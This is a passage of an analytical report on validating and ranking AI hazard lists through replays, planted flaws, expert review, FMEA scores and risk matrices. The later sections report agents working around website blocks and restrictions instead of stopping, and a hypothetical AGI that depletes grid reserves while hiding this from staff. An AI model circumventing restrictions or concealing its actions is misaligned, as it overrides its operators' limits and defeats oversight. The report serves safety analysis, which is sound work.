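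Merging all of one model's runs into a single analyst's list therefore makes sense. Varying the wording of the instructions is probably more useful than repeating them. Models from different companies should have separate lists, but they were trained on much of the same public text, so two of them should count for less than two people who have worked in different parts of the system.

### A procedure for combining analysts

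The following procedure combines the results above with the simple models of pooling, using the AI-run electricity grid as the example. No study has tested the whole procedure on an AI system.

1. **Recruit for different knowledge.** Dallat and Salmon, in *Developing a Systems Approach to Risk Assessment in the Led Outdoor Activity*, recommend analysts from across the system, and Dallat adds that a mix of field experts and human factors specialists appears to find more risks. For the grid, five people might be two control-room operators, an engineer who builds AI agents, a regulator and a specialist in the chosen method. The two operators provide the pair from the same profession. At least one of the five should know little of the AGI safety literature, since everyone who has read it will tend to remember the same hazards.

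2. **Have everyone work alone first.** Each person gets the same description, method and time limit, and hands in a list before seeing anyone else's. Discussion comes later. The AI models should also work separately, and people should see the AI lists only after finishing their own. Otherwise a long and fluent AI list could steer all five of them towards the same items.

3. **Merge by a written rule.** As when scoring lists, the team writes the matching rule first and two people apply it separately. For the grid, two items might count as the same hazard if they involve the same dangerous state, whatever its cause. The team keeps every distinct item, along with a record of who listed it. Reviewers who don't know the source then check each item against the description, and give a reason for anything they reject.

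4. **Report the overlap with the list.** The report should give the number of analysts, the length of each list, the overlap for every pair, and the number of items that only one analyst found. It should also give the capture-recapture estimates under a strict and a lenient matching rule, and say which sources the analysts had all read. If 60 of 100 accepted hazards came from only one analyst each, a sixth person would probably add more, and the team should recruit one before calling the list finished.

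## Checking the list when the system cannot be observed

Nobody can observe an AGI to check which hazards on a list are real. People can still test how the list was made, for instance by checking whether the method would have revealed a past accident or whether the analysts notice flaws in a written description. They can also compare old lists of AGI hazards with the behaviour of newer AI systems. Several of these checks can expose errors in a list, but none can confirm that it is correct.

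Other industries offer limited guidance on validation. Goerlandt, Khakzad and Reniers (2017), in *Validity and validation of safety-related quantitative risk analysis*, point out that several industries rely on quantitative risk analysis, which puts numbers on risks, but that researchers have paid much less attention to whether it is valid. *The State of the Practice in Validation of Model-Based Safety Analysis* examined 151 papers from one safety journal. It found no link between how often researchers considered validation and the industry, country, type of model or stage of the system's life, so an AI company has no obvious industry to copy. *Validation in Risk and Hazard Analysis in Safety-Critical Industries*, a thesis that works towards a framework for validating STPA, also notes that validation has received little explicit attention.

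Lee, Landucci and colleagues (2019), in *Validation of Dynamic Risk Analysis Supporting Integrated Operations Across Systems*, tried three established ways of validating a method for tracking risk at oil and gas installations. They compared its results with past accidents at similar installations and with a parallel analysis by another method, and they considered review by technical experts. All three approaches need adapting for an AGI, because there are no similar systems to compare it with and no experts who have worked with one.

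### Replaying a past accident

In a replay, an organiser collects documents written before a known accident and gives them to analysts who don't know what happened. The analysts list hazards in the usual way, and a scorer checks whether the list includes the one that led to the accident. A replay has a big advantage over scoring against an expert's list because the correct answer comes from a real event.

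In 2013, the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), which does research for the electricity industry, published a comparison of several hazard analysis methods. One system it covered was a nuclear plant's high pressure coolant injection system, which pumps water into the reactor if it loses coolant while still under high pressure. STPA reportedly found a flaw behind a real event. *Generating Executable Software Requirements Through Hazard Analysis*, a set of slides about STPA, describes the work as a "blind study to test multiple methods" and includes the question of which methods could identify the accident.

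The slides don't explain what "blind" meant. It could mean that the analysts didn't know about the accident, or that the scorer didn't know which method produced each list. These arrangements prevent different errors, and a good replay needs both. Anyone citing the result in favour of STPA would first need to find out who chose the documents, whether any analyst had worked on a similar plant, how many items each team listed, and who decided that an item matched the accident.

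EPRI was more cautious. Clark (2019) reports that, after researching digital control systems, EPRI found no single method adequate for their hazards. It suggested combining two established methods instead of inventing a new one. The US government's Sandia National Laboratories then built a procedure from elements of STPA and fault trees. So the EPRI work is some evidence for including STPA, but not for using it alone.

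One accident is also a very small sample for comparing methods. Suppose five teams each use a different method, and each method has an independent 0.3 chance of revealing the hazard. The chance that exactly one team finds it is 5 × 0.3 × 0.7⁴ = 0.36, so in more than a third of such trials one method would look best even though all five were equally good.

Testing analysts on more accidents makes the estimate of their hit rate more precise, but slowly. If they find the hazard behind 12 of 20 accidents, the 95% confidence interval still runs from about 39% to 78%. Public databases, such as the European Commission's database of major industrial accidents, can supply the cases. Lee and colleagues add that such a comparison may show that a method is better at finding component failures than human errors, so results are worth reporting separately for each type of cause. For an AGI, the most relevant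 cases would be accidents in which automation worked as specified and people misunderstood what it was doing.

The organiser can easily reveal the answer accidentally. *Forecasts or fortune-telling* (Rae and Alexander, 2017), a review of research on expert judgement, describes how experts favour whichever topic the briefing covers in most detail. If the organiser supplies thirty pages about the valve that failed and two about everything else, most analysts will concentrate on the valve. Rae and Alexander suggest letting experts find information themselves. In a replay, that could mean giving analysts an index of the whole archive and letting them request documents.

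A team can also succeed by listing almost everything, so the organiser should set the same maximum length for every list. If an AI model writes the list, the organiser should use accidents that became public after the model's training ended, because a model trained on the accident report may recall the accident instead of working out the hazard.

Even a well-run replay tests a method only on dangers that have already harmed someone. A method that would have revealed 15 of 20 past accidents is clearly better than one that would have revealed five, but none of those accidents involved an AGI.

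### Following a system that exists now

Analysts can also work from the design of an AI system that is about to go into use, then compare their list with what happens. For example, they might analyse the hospital's AI scheduler before its launch and give a dated copy of the list to someone outside the project. Observers who have not seen the list would then spend a year recording dangerous states, such as wards with too few qualified nurses, whether or not a patient was harmed.

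This is the most informative check because it tests predictions about AI against later events. It also gives analysts feedback that they can't get from work on AGI. Rae and Alexander argue that people gain expertise from experience only when they get clear feedback on their predictions.

Nobody should keep a serious hazard secret to protect the experiment. The designers should see the list and fix what they can, and the analysts should record each change. If the designers add a rule that stops the scheduler from calling in anyone who has just worked a night shift, the absence of exhausted replacements is not evidence for or against the prediction, so the analysts should leave that item out of the score.

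Broccia, Lelii and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Hazard Analysis for Socio-Technical Processes*, analysed existing systems but did not do this kind of follow-up. They adapted hazard analysis to look for unfair treatment and applied it to recruitment at a machinery company and a public higher-education institution. They reconstructed each recruitment process from interviews and staff checked the result, so the descriptions involved much less guesswork than a description of an AGI would. Practitioners then confirmed that the hazards, which affected up to 27% of the elements in a process, were relevant.

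Those practitioners knew the process far better than anyone knows an AGI. But members of the organisations had also supplied knowledge for the analysis, so their approval was not fully independent, and judging a hazard relevant does not show that it occurs. Suppose one hazard was that interviewers copy the scores of colleagues who marked a candidate earlier. Researchers could hide those scores from half of the interviewers for a year and see whether their marks differed more.

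A hazard can be real even if it does not occur during a year of observation. Suppose the list for the hospital includes a nurse working without the minimum rest, and observers check 52 weekly rotas without finding a case. At 95% confidence, the true rate could still be as high as about 6% of rotas, or three a year. Slow changes are even easier to miss. Barrett and colleagues distinguish a quick, overt loss of control from a gradual one in which threats and vulnerabilities accumulate. A one-year follow-up could end well before a gradual loss became visible.

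Success with today's systems may not carry over to an AGI, but analysts can look for signs of whether it will. AI companies release new versions often, so the same team could analyse several generations of one product, each before its release. If the team finds 60% of the dangerous states in one version, 55% in the next and 40% in a much more capable third, nobody should expect it to find 60% of an AGI's. Steady results over several generations would be mildly encouraging, though an AGI might still differ from the last version more than the versions differed from each other.

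### Planting hazards in the description

The team that commissions a list can also test its analysts by having someone outside the analysis write flaws into a copy of the description. A scorer then counts how many the analysts find. For the electricity grid, a rule on page 4 might let the AGI count imported power as reserve, while according to page 19 the import cable closes for maintenance every August. An analyst has to connect the two to see that the grid could have no real reserve that month.

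The copy should also contain decoys, which look dangerous but have a safeguard elsewhere in the text. Page 7 might let the AGI cut off whole districts in an emergency, and page 22 might explain that hospitals are on separate circuits that the AGI can't switch. Decoys provide a definite number of items that an analyst should reject. Without that number, most hazard lists are hard to score.

| With 10 planted hazards and 10 decoys | Analyst A | Analyst B |
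|---|---|---|
| Planted hazards found | 8 | 7 |
| Decoys listed as hazards | 6 | 1 |
| Hit rate | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| False alarm rate | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| Sensitivity index | 0.60 | 0.80 |

Analyst A found more of the planted hazards but was only slightly better than chance overall, because A also accepted most of the decoys. Without the decoys, A would have looked like the better analyst.

The closest well-studied equivalent comes from expert forecasting. In the Classical Method, organisers first ask experts "seed" questions whose answers only the organisers know, then give more weight in the real exercise to the experts who do well. Rae and Alexander describe a dispute over whether this works. The method's critics, Bolger and Rowe, argue that seed questions mainly reward skill at expressing probabilities, so someone who knows little but is realistic about their uncertainty could outscore a knowledgeable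 but overconfident expert. Roger Cooke, who defends the method, replies that the weights are supposed to reward that realism, and he sees no reason why it would not carry over to the real questions. Researchers were still arguing about this 25 years after the method first appeared.

The same doubt applies more strongly to tests that use planted hazards. These tests measure whether an analyst reads closely and connects distant facts, which are useful skills for any hazard analysis, but not whether the analyst can think of a danger that nobody has written down. A poor score is therefore a good reason to retrain or replace an analyst, but a good score is only a minimum qualification.

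Finding 80% of the planted hazards does not show that analysts also found 80% of the real ones. That inference is a form of capture-recapture in which the planted hazards serve as the marked fish, and like the estimates from two lists, it leaves out any hazard that nobody involved could imagine.

Before the analysis, two other people should read the altered copy and agree that each planted flaw is a hazard under the description and that each decoy is safe. The analysts then need to make the real list from the clean version, and a team that has seen one set of flaws needs a new set for its next test.

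### Comparing the list with lists made elsewhere

The MIT AI Risk Repository, a public database that gathers risks from many published frameworks and sorts them into areas, is a convenient place to start looking for other people's lists of AI hazards. A team should finish its own list before opening the database, because a list written with the database open will naturally resemble it.

Agreement with these lists is weak evidence because the people who wrote them have often read the same papers, a problem that also affected the estimates of missed hazards. The methods can also be too similar. Lee and colleagues compared their method with another from the same industry that also scores a set of indicators and adds up the weighted results. If two such methods give similar answers, their shared design may be the reason. Lee and colleagues report that Goerlandt and colleagues regard comparison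 with a parallel analysis mainly as a way to assess a method's coverage and the reliability of its results.

The gaps are more useful. For each area in which the team has listed nothing, someone should record one of these answers:

- The team overlooked it, and adds a hazard.
- The description rules it out, in which case the record cites the sentence that does so.
- It lies outside the scope that the team chose at the start.
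- The area is too vague for anyone to tell.

Suppose the team analysing the grid has listed no hazards under malicious use. Someone then thinks of an attacker who feeds the AGI false weather forecasts so that it prepares for the wrong demand, and the team adds this. Under misinformation, the team could add a forged message that appears to come from the AGI and persuades staff to shut down a power station. They might miss this hazard if they dismissed the area because a power grid doesn't publish anything, so it is worth spending a few minutes on an area before declaring it out of scope.

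A hazard list can cover more areas and still be less useful. Suppose a database has 20 areas. A team that writes one vague sentence for each area covers 100% of them, while a team that writes 60 detailed hazards in 12 areas covers 60%. The grid's designers would probably learn much more from the second team, so coverage should be reported with the number of hazards and their level of detail.

The team also should not reject a hazard just because no other list contains it. If the team believes that two regional AGIs could both count on the same spare power station, it should keep that hazard even if every published framework discusses only one AI at a time.

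### Asking outside experts

Many teams will want outside experts to judge whether their hazards are plausible. These experts will approve many false alarms, because people can imagine a lot that never happens.

Suppose a list has 50 real hazards and 50 false alarms. Reviewers keep the items they find plausible, which include 45 of the real hazards and 35 of the false alarms. The share of real hazards on the list rises only from 50% to 56% (45 of 80), and the reviewers have rejected five real hazards.

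A team can estimate how readily its reviewers approve items by mixing in some that the system's description clearly rules out. If the reviewers approve seven out of ten of those, their approval of the remaining items is weak evidence that those items are valid.

Rae and Alexander examined when expert judgements of safety deserve special trust. They studied estimates of how likely major accidents are, not lists of hazards, but calling a hazard plausible is also a rough judgement of likelihood. They identify three advantages an expert might have: private information, an understanding of causes, and general forecasting skill.

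Private information helps less than it seems to, because the accidents that matter most are too rare to leave much data. In one study that Rae and Alexander cite, insurance underwriters judged death rates only slightly better than lay people did, although they worked with such figures regularly. On questions about the future, experts are no more accurate than lay people, yet they give narrower ranges. Staff at an AI company know things about its unreleased models that outsiders don't, which is a good reason to include some of them, but they have no private information about an AGI.

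General forecasting skill seems to exist. Researchers have used forecasting competitions to find people who predict world events unusually well. But the questions were mostly about politics and other news, and Rae and Alexander note that these people may have known more about current affairs.

That leaves understanding of causes, where Rae and Alexander conclude that experts plausibly deserve special standing, but "only for well understood local causal mechanisms". An engineer can predict whether a bridge will hold a given load, and climate scientists can estimate how a given amount of carbon dioxide will affect temperature. Predicting how governments will respond to climate change is very different, because nobody can say which influences belong in the model.

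Many AGI hazards combine steps of both kinds. Take the scenario in which the AGI keeps electricity prices low by running the grid without reserve capacity:

| Step | Who can judge it | What they can base it on |
|---|---|---|
| Holding less reserve lowers the price | A specialist in electricity markets | Market rules and past prices |
| The AGI runs down the reserve and hides this from staff | Nobody with much confidence | Experience with weaker AI systems |
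| The largest power station stops without warning | A grid engineer | Records of past failures |
| Demand exceeds supply and a blackout follows | A grid engineer | Physics and simulations |

Five grid engineers might all call this scenario credible, but none of them has special knowledge of the second step. Their approval should count only for the last two steps, and the whole scenario is no better supported than its weakest step.

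Rae and Alexander found mixed evidence on whether splitting a scenario into steps makes forecasts more accurate, since the division can itself be wrong. For example, the AGI might never need to hide anything if nobody at the grid company looks at the reserve figures. Reviewers should therefore see the whole scenario first and say whether the same harm could happen in another way.

The choice of reviewers can also decide the result. In some studies of expert judgement, researchers chose the "correct" answers themselves. Rae and Alexander warn that experts who appear to do better may simply share the researchers' values and assumptions. If a team believes an AGI will seek power and picks five reviewers who have published the same view, they will probably praise its list. At least one reviewer should disagree with the team about AGI.

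Asking reviewers to find omissions and contradictions is more productive than asking for their approval. Rae and Alexander point out that on some problems the right answer is obvious once somebody has found it, so one person can easily convince a group. Estimating the likelihood of an accident is not such a problem, but finding some of the gaps in a hazard list is closer to one. If a reviewer notices that the description gives nobody the authority to disconnect the AGI at night, the team can confirm this by reading the description, without having to trust the reviewer's forecasting. The doctor who told the two hospital teams that they had left out checking for allergies gave them this kind of help.

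Consulting experts can do harm if their names make the list look better tested than it is. Rae and Alexander object to elaborate methods of collecting and combining opinions because these methods increase "apparent validity" without a matching increase in accuracy. They use the term "probative blindness" for activities that reassure an organisation but cannot show whether it is safe. Having someone certify the analysis does not solve the problem either. Rae, Alexander and McDermid, writing about quantitative risk assessment, describe telling good analyses from bad ones as "a black art".

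A report that cites outside reviewers should therefore state what each of them read, which steps they felt able to judge, what they rejected and what they added. The number of reviewers alone does not show how carefully they read the list.

### Comparing older AGI lists with later events

Some published lists of AGI hazards are older than the AI agents now in use. None of those agents is an AGI as these studies define it, but many AGI hazards concern abilities that agents already have to some degree. Researchers can therefore compare the lists with recorded incidents, although this is the easiest of these checks to get wrong.

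By 16 October 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's article "OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents" (October 2026). Anthropic's report *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) described its model Claude taking unintended actions on real websites. In most cases, Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping.

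A determined scorer could put the same simple incident under any of the five categories in Salmon and colleagues' 2024 study of an AGI-run combat aircraft. For example, a website might block an agent, and the agent might get around the block to finish its task, as in the incidents the companies described. This makes the list hard to test, although it seems a good candidate because it appeared two years earlier.

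| Category | Argument for a match |
|---|---|
| Sub-optimal performance | The job included respecting the block, so the agent did it badly |
| Goal alignment | The agent put its task ahead of other things its owner wanted |
| Super-intelligence | The agent got past a barrier that people had expected to hold |
| Over-control | The agent took a decision that belonged to a person |
| Enfeeblement | Staff had come to rely on the agent and were no longer watching it |

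Some of these arguments are strained, but a scorer who wants a match needs only one. Scored this way, the categories would probably cover all 19 of OpenAI's cases, and a newspaper could report that researchers had predicted every one. But the categories would also cover almost any other incident, so matching all 19 wouldn't show that the list had predicted them.

Salmon and colleagues sorted risks into categories to decide which ones need new controls, and their system was a military aircraft, not an office assistant, so this isn't a criticism of their study. The individual risks behind the categories are more specific and would make a fairer test.

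Scoring a list against invented incidents as well as real ones can show whether it is too broad. Someone writes 19 short accounts of AI misbehaviour that never happened, in the same style as the real accounts, and shuffles the two sets together. A scorer who doesn't know which are real then checks each account against the list. If 18 real incidents and 17 invented ones match, the list hardly distinguishes between the two. A narrower list might match only nine real incidents and two invented ones, but that would be better evidence that its authors foresaw something.

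The best protection is to settle the matching rules before the events. *Long range subjective probability* is a good example from world politics. It scored experts' answers to questions that the psychologist Philip Tetlock's project posed in 1988 and 1997 about changes in national borders and in which countries were nuclear powers. The questions became fully resolvable only in 2022. Whether a border has moved is usually clear, so the forecasters had little room to reinterpret their answers afterwards.

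The researchers chose these subjects to give the forecasters a fair chance of success, because borders and nuclear status change slowly and rarely, and the changes have known antecedents. AI doesn't have these advantages. A company also can't wait 25 years to check its predictions, so it needs to include hazards that could appear in systems within a year or two.

Broad categories can be rewritten as statements of that kind. These three are examples:

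| Category | Narrower hazard, written beforehand | Would match | Would not match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal alignment | An agent finishes its task by doing something that its written instructions forbid | It uses a colleague's password after being told not to | It misreads a date and books the wrong flight |
| Over-control | An agent carries out an action reserved for a named person, without asking that person | It approves a payment that only the finance director may approve | It recommends the payment, and the director approves it without reading |
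| Enfeeblement | Staff can no longer do a task within the usual time when the agent is unavailable, although they could before it arrived | Clerks take three days over a one-day job during an outage | Clerks could do the job but decide to wait for the agent |

The rules also need to specify which dates count, how serious an incident has to be, and which sources of incident reports to use, such as the companies' own reports and one public database. Two people should then apply the rules separately, as with any other matching.

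Under those rules, a miss is an incident in the named sources, within the specified dates and serious enough to count, that fits none of the listed hazards. For example, if the list contained only the three statements in the table, serious harm caused by an agent following its instructions perfectly would be a miss. A listed hazard that has not yet appeared counts as a false alarm only if observers watched the right kind of system, in the conditions the hazard requires, for a period agreed beforehand. Otherwise, whether it is a false alarm remains undecided.

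Even good rules can't fix the incident record. Companies decide what to publish, and those that monitor their agents closely will have more to disclose. Also, nobody writes an incident report when an agent successfully hides its actions, so a list that gives a lot of space to concealment will look worse than it is.

A hazard list should also outperform a simple baseline. An engineer with no training in hazard analysis could spend an hour listing ways AI agents might misbehave, and would very likely include "ignores a restriction to finish the job". If that list matches as many later incidents as one that took a team six months, the team's method has added little, at least for hazards that have already begun to appear.

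The incidents of 2026 can help people write better rules, but they can't also be used to test those rules. Whoever wrote the three statements in the table already knew that agents had worked around restrictions, so the match between the first statement and Anthropic's report is no evidence that the rules can predict incidents. A fair test would compare dated, published rules with incidents that became known only afterward.

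## Ranking the hazards and deciding what the list can support

Most organisations can't deal with every hazard on a list at once, so they usually rate how severe and how likely each one is, then rank the hazards by the result. These ratings add their own errors to those already in the list. Some uses of a hazard list depend heavily on the ratings, while others hardly need them.

### How one point can reverse an order

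In FMEA, a team rates each failure from 1 to 10 on three scales: severity, occurrence (how often it happens) and detection, where 10 means that staff are very unlikely to notice it in time. Multiplying the three ratings gives the risk priority number. Here are two hazards for the hospital's AI scheduler:

| Hazard | Severity | Occurrence | Detection | Risk priority number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intensive care has no nurse trained to use a ventilator | 9 | 3 | 8 | 216 |
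| The same few nurses get most of the night shifts | 3 | 8 | 8 | 192 |
| The same hazard, with severity one point higher | 4 | 8 | 8 | 256 |

The hospital would deal with the missing ventilator nurse first under the original ratings, which come from an example by Shebl and colleagues. It would deal with the unfair night shifts first if one person raised their severity rating by a point. That point adds 64 to the night-shift hazard's score, because its other two ratings multiply to 64, but would add only 24 to the ventilator hazard's score.

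Very different hazards can also get the same score. The product of three ratings can take only 120 of the values from 1 to 1,000, and 24 different combinations give a score of 120. For example, a deadly failure that staff usually catch (severity 10, occurrence 6, detection 2) ties with a trivial one they rarely notice (2, 6 and 10). The underlying problem is that the ratings only put failures in order. A severity of 8 is worse than a severity of 4, but nobody has established that it is twice as bad, so the product has no clear meaning.

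The car industry's current FMEA handbook replaces the risk priority number with an "action priority", which gives the most weight to severity and the least to detection, according to VDA QMC's summary, *AIAG and VDA-FMEA-Handbook* (2023).

The old number has a narrower defence. In *PTCOG Treatment Efficiency Subcommittee Risk Assessment Report on Patient-Specific Quality Assurance*, Emert, Vallhagen Dahlgren and colleagues (2026) scored 44 possible failures in proton therapy, first with no checks on individual treatment plans and then with each of three kinds of check. The total score fell by 40.3% with checks of the machine's log files, 34.7% with physical measurements and 8.5% with a second dose calculation. They accept the criticisms above and claim only that the scores can compare safeguards against a shared starting point, if readers look at broad patterns and not at single failures.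 This use is reasonable but doesn't justify ranking the hazards themselves, and the first two checks scored closely enough that another group of experts might reverse their order.

Raters also disagree about the scores that go into the product. In *Real-time gated proton therapy* (Koh, Tan and colleagues, 2025), three medical physicists rated 96 possible failures at a cancer centre in Singapore. Their agreement on severity was high, at 0.83 to 0.95 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Agreement on the risk priority number ranged from 0.46 to 0.95, depending on the stage of treatment. When three radiation therapists also rated the failures in the treatment stage, agreement on the detection scores fell from 0.89 to 0.30.

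Even the differences between individual physicists' ratings could change whether a risk counted as acceptable. For a patient breathing irregularly, they rated occurrence at 4 to 5, detection at 5 to 8 and severity at 6 to 8. Ratings within those ranges give scores from 120 to 320 when multiplied. The centre treated 125 as the limit of acceptable risk, though Koh and colleagues acknowledge that this limit is arbitrary.

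Hospitals can disagree even more widely. In *A bi-institutional multi-disciplinary failure mode and effects analysis*, a corrupted spreadsheet for calculating treatment times ranked first at one institution and fifteenth at the other, mainly because their detection ratings differed by almost a factor of three. One institution routinely checked the calculation a second time, and its raters may have taken this check into account despite instructions not to.

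### Risk matrices

A risk matrix is a grid with likelihood along one side and severity along the other, in which each cell has a rating such as "low" or "high". Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, makes four objections:

- **Poor resolution.** A typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small share of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, for example less than 10%. Very different risks can get the same rating.
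- **Errors.** A smaller risk can get a higher rating than a larger one.
- **Poor use of money.** The ratings alone can't show how to divide a budget among safeguards.
- **Ambiguity.** Users have to interpret the categories, and two people may give the same risk opposite ratings.

The second objection is most serious when the more severe hazards are also the less likely ones. Suppose the hospital calls a hazard likely if it has at least a 50% chance of happening in a year, and severe if it would postpone at least 50 operations. A hazard that is neither gets a "low" rating, and one that is either likely or severe gets "medium".

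| Hazard | Chance in a year | Operations postponed | Average per year | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wards are short of nurses over a holiday | 45% | 40 | 18 | Low |
| Replacements arrive late | 60% | 10 | 6 | Medium |
| The scheduler fails and there is no rota | 10% | 60 | 6 | Medium |

The hazard that would postpone three times as many operations on average has the lowest rating. Ranking the three hazards at random would give a better order more often than not. Cox calls matrices "worse than useless" in such cases, and the blog Eight to Late (2009) points out that such cases are quite common, because many projects face a mix of frequent small problems and rare large ones. AI hazards probably follow the same pattern. Agents that work around a minor restriction are already a familiar problem, while a permanent loss of human control has never happened.

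Better categories can fix part of this. *Improving risk matrices* (2012) recommends logarithmic axes, on which each step multiplies the likelihood or the severity by the same factor. If the hospital used fivefold steps, with one boundary at 20% and the other at 25 operations, the holiday shortage would be in the upper band on both scales and correctly rank first. The risk consultant Julian Talbot (2018) concedes that matrices can mislead when their users are inexperienced or biased, but values them as a quick way to focus a discussion. He also objects that the only table of consequences in Cox's article is a poor example, and that the article doesn't properly describe the likelihood levels. His objection is fair for badly defined matrices, but good definitions don't help a team that has no idea which band a hazard belongs in.

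*Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (Krisper, 2021) discusses 24 problems and recommends replacing matrices with fully quantitative methods. That would remove the faults that come from using categories, but someone would have to estimate the probabilities. Nuclear engineers have tested how well experts do this.

### How far likelihood estimates spread

Human reliability analysts estimate how likely a plant's operators are to fail at a particular task. In *The International HRA Empirical Study*, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published in 2014, thirteen teams of analysts made such estimates for emergencies at a nuclear power station. Fourteen crews of licensed operators then faced the same emergencies in a full-scale simulator in Norway. The crews did not know the scenarios in advance, and the assessors finished reviewing the predictions before they saw the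 crews' results.

The organisers described two types of emergency in detail, a burst tube in a steam generator and a loss of the water supply to the generators, each in an easier and a harder version. They also defined each failure strictly. Even after they set aside the highest and lowest estimate for each failure, the remaining estimates typically differed by a factor of about 100 for the burst tube, so one team might put a failure at 0.1% and another at 10%. For the loss of water, they typically differed by a factor of about 10.

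Many teams were too optimistic about the hardest tasks. In the harder version of the burst tube, 7 of the 14 crews failed to identify and isolate the damaged generator in time, while one team had estimated a 2% chance of failure. For another task that every crew failed, a different team had estimated 2.5%. Crews had to keep interpreting the situation while following the emergency procedures, but both teams had assumed that they would no longer need to diagnose the problem by then. Other teams correctly identified what would make a task difficult but didn't raise their estimates to match.

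None of the methods consistently overestimated or underestimated failure rates, so scaling a method's figures up or down would not correct them. The estimates for easy tasks were also almost impossible to check. If no crew out of 14 fails, the true failure rate could still be anywhere from about 0.01% to 13%. Estimates for serious AGI hazards would be hard to check for the same reason, and there would be no simulator to run even 14 trials.

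Most methods had only one team, so the first study couldn't separate the method's effect from the team's. *Lessons Learned from the US HRA Empirical Study* (Liao, Forester and colleagues, 2014) describes a second study that could. Two teams used each of four methods, and a ninth team used a hybrid. The teams visited the American plant, watched a crew train and interviewed its instructors. For most tasks, estimates from teams using the same method differed by a factor of about ten or less.

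Liao and colleagues trace much of this remaining spread to choices the methods leave to analysts, such as how to divide up a task, how long each step takes and whether operators would notice and correct a mistake. A more detailed analysis of the scenario did not always produce a more accurate number. Practice may also have helped narrow the spread, because some analysts had taken part in the first study and most knew its results. Forester, Liao and colleagues report in *The U.S. HRA Empirical Study* (2016) that the two studies found broadly the same strengths and weaknesses in the methods.

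The ranking of the tasks was more reliable than the numerical estimates, at least in the second study. Most methods ranked the tasks correctly by difficulty, apart from some confusion over the two hardest, and every team identified the easiest one, although their estimates for it varied widely. In the first study, many teams got the order wrong too. At the ammonia store, the order was also more reliable than the frequencies among teams that ranked by probability. So a coarse ranking of familiar events can be useful even when the probabilities behind it are poor.

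These analysts were estimating the behaviour of trained people who follow written procedures in a type of plant that has existed for decades. Estimates for an AGI would probably vary more. Even if they varied only tenfold, a team that puts one hazard at 1% and another at 3% would have little reason to believe the second is more likely.

### Whether to rank AI hazards at all

Carlucci and colleagues decided not to rank the hazards they found at their generic AI company. Estimating severity and likelihood would have required records of how often things go wrong and models of the consequences, neither of which is public. They thought numbers without this basis would give a false impression of rigour. They left the ranking to people inside a company who can see its incident history and how much work its reviewers get through.

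Quantitative modelling is more advanced for some other AI risks. The research organisation SaferAI has modelled the use of AI in cyberattacks by dividing an attack into steps, estimating a probability for each and combining them into an overall risk. The modellers could use an established catalogue of the steps attackers take and decades of records of real attacks. Carlucci and colleagues, one of whom works at SaferAI and helped with the cyber modelling, argue that the same approach fails for loss of control because there is no agreed way to divide it into steps, no catastrophic case on record, and no mature test of how inclined an AI is to behave dangerously.

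Dividing a scenario into steps also doesn't remove uncertainty about the steps. Suppose a scenario has four steps, and the probability estimate for each could be wrong by a factor of three in either direction. If all four errors are in the same direction, the scenario's estimated probability is wrong by a factor of 3⁴ = 81. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel, and a factor of about nine is more typical.

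The case for ranking hazards is that somebody has to decide which to address first. Koessler and Schuett favoured risk matrices for this reason. A company that has identified 60 hazards but has only enough engineers to work on ten must choose ten. Without a written ranking, it may choose those that are easiest to fix or that most worry a senior manager, and outsiders cannot question the choice.

Both positions are reasonable for the people who hold them, because outside researchers can publish an unranked list, whereas a company has to act. A company could still avoid multiplying guessed scores by sorting hazards into a few groups, based on the worst harm that could plausibly follow and whether anyone could reverse it. The Singapore physicists agreed much more on severity than on the combined score. Severity ratings can still be consistently wrong, though. Shebl's hospital teams mostly rated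 the severity of failures at 5 to 7 out of 10, while staff who reported matching incidents recorded little or no harm. Within each group, the company could start with the hazards that are cheapest to remove, and use likelihood only where it has records.

A team that does multiply ratings can at least check which parts of the order stay the same if each rating could be off by one point. The ventilator hazard's score could then be as low as 8 × 2 × 7 = 112, and the night-shift hazard's as high as 4 × 9 × 9 = 324, so their order is unknown. A misprinted ward name with ratings of 2, 3 and 3 could reach only 3 × 4 × 4 = 48, so it stays below the ventilator hazard. This test is lenient, because raters often differ by more than a point.

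### What each use of a list demands

The studies described earlier found weak to moderate reliability for STPA, EAST-BL and Net-HARMS. Whether that is good enough depends on the consequences of omitting a hazard or listing a false one.

| Use | What the list needs | Is weak to moderate reliability enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting design changes | Some real hazards that designers can fix | Yes |
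| Choosing what to test | Hazards specific enough to test | Yes, if testers also search beyond the list |
| Supporting a safety case | Every important hazard, with evidence of control | Only for arguments about the listed hazards |
| Meeting the EU Code's duties | A structured search and an estimate for each risk | To show that the company searched, not that it found everything |
| Dropping low-ranked hazards | A dependable ranking | Only where the gap is very wide |
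| Claiming completeness | Very little that another team could add | No |

**Prompting design changes** requires the least from the hazard list. If an analyst notices that the grid's AGI can revise its own operating limits, the designers can confirm this from the description and require an engineer's approval for each revision. The change is worth making even if a second analyst would have missed the problem. False alarms take up some engineering time, so expensive changes need more evidence than cheap ones.

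When a team uses the list to **choose what to test**, the tests can rule out some false alarms. But the team may not test for hazards missing from the list, and a long run of passed tests would then look more reassuring than it should. Setting aside part of the budget for testers who haven't seen the list would reduce this problem. For an AGI, many of the tests will have to wait or use weaker systems as stand-ins.

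A **safety case**, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use, must claim both that the company has controlled each listed hazard and that the list contains all the important ones. A hazard analysis can support the first claim much better than the second. Suppose a list contains half of a system's hazards, all equally risky, and safeguards cut the risk from each listed hazard by 90%. The total risk falls by only 45%. Even perfect safeguards would cut it by only 50%, so beyond a certain point the company would gain more by looking for missing hazards than by improving its safeguards. Because the list may be incomplete, the safety case should also describe how the company will notice and respond to a hazard that nobody listed.

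The July 2025 version of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires companies that sign it to assess and reduce systemic risks. They must follow a structured process to identify these risks and always consider four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. They must then estimate the probability and severity of each risk, using a risk matrix or another format. Signatories therefore can't stop at an unranked list of hazards, as Carlucci and colleagues did.

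A hazard analysis fits the first of these duties well because it records where the company looked. The four named risks also give every company the same starting headings, but two companies could still describe very different ways of losing control. A regulator could ask for a second, independent analysis of one of the four risks and compare the two, which would take far less work than repeating the whole assessment.

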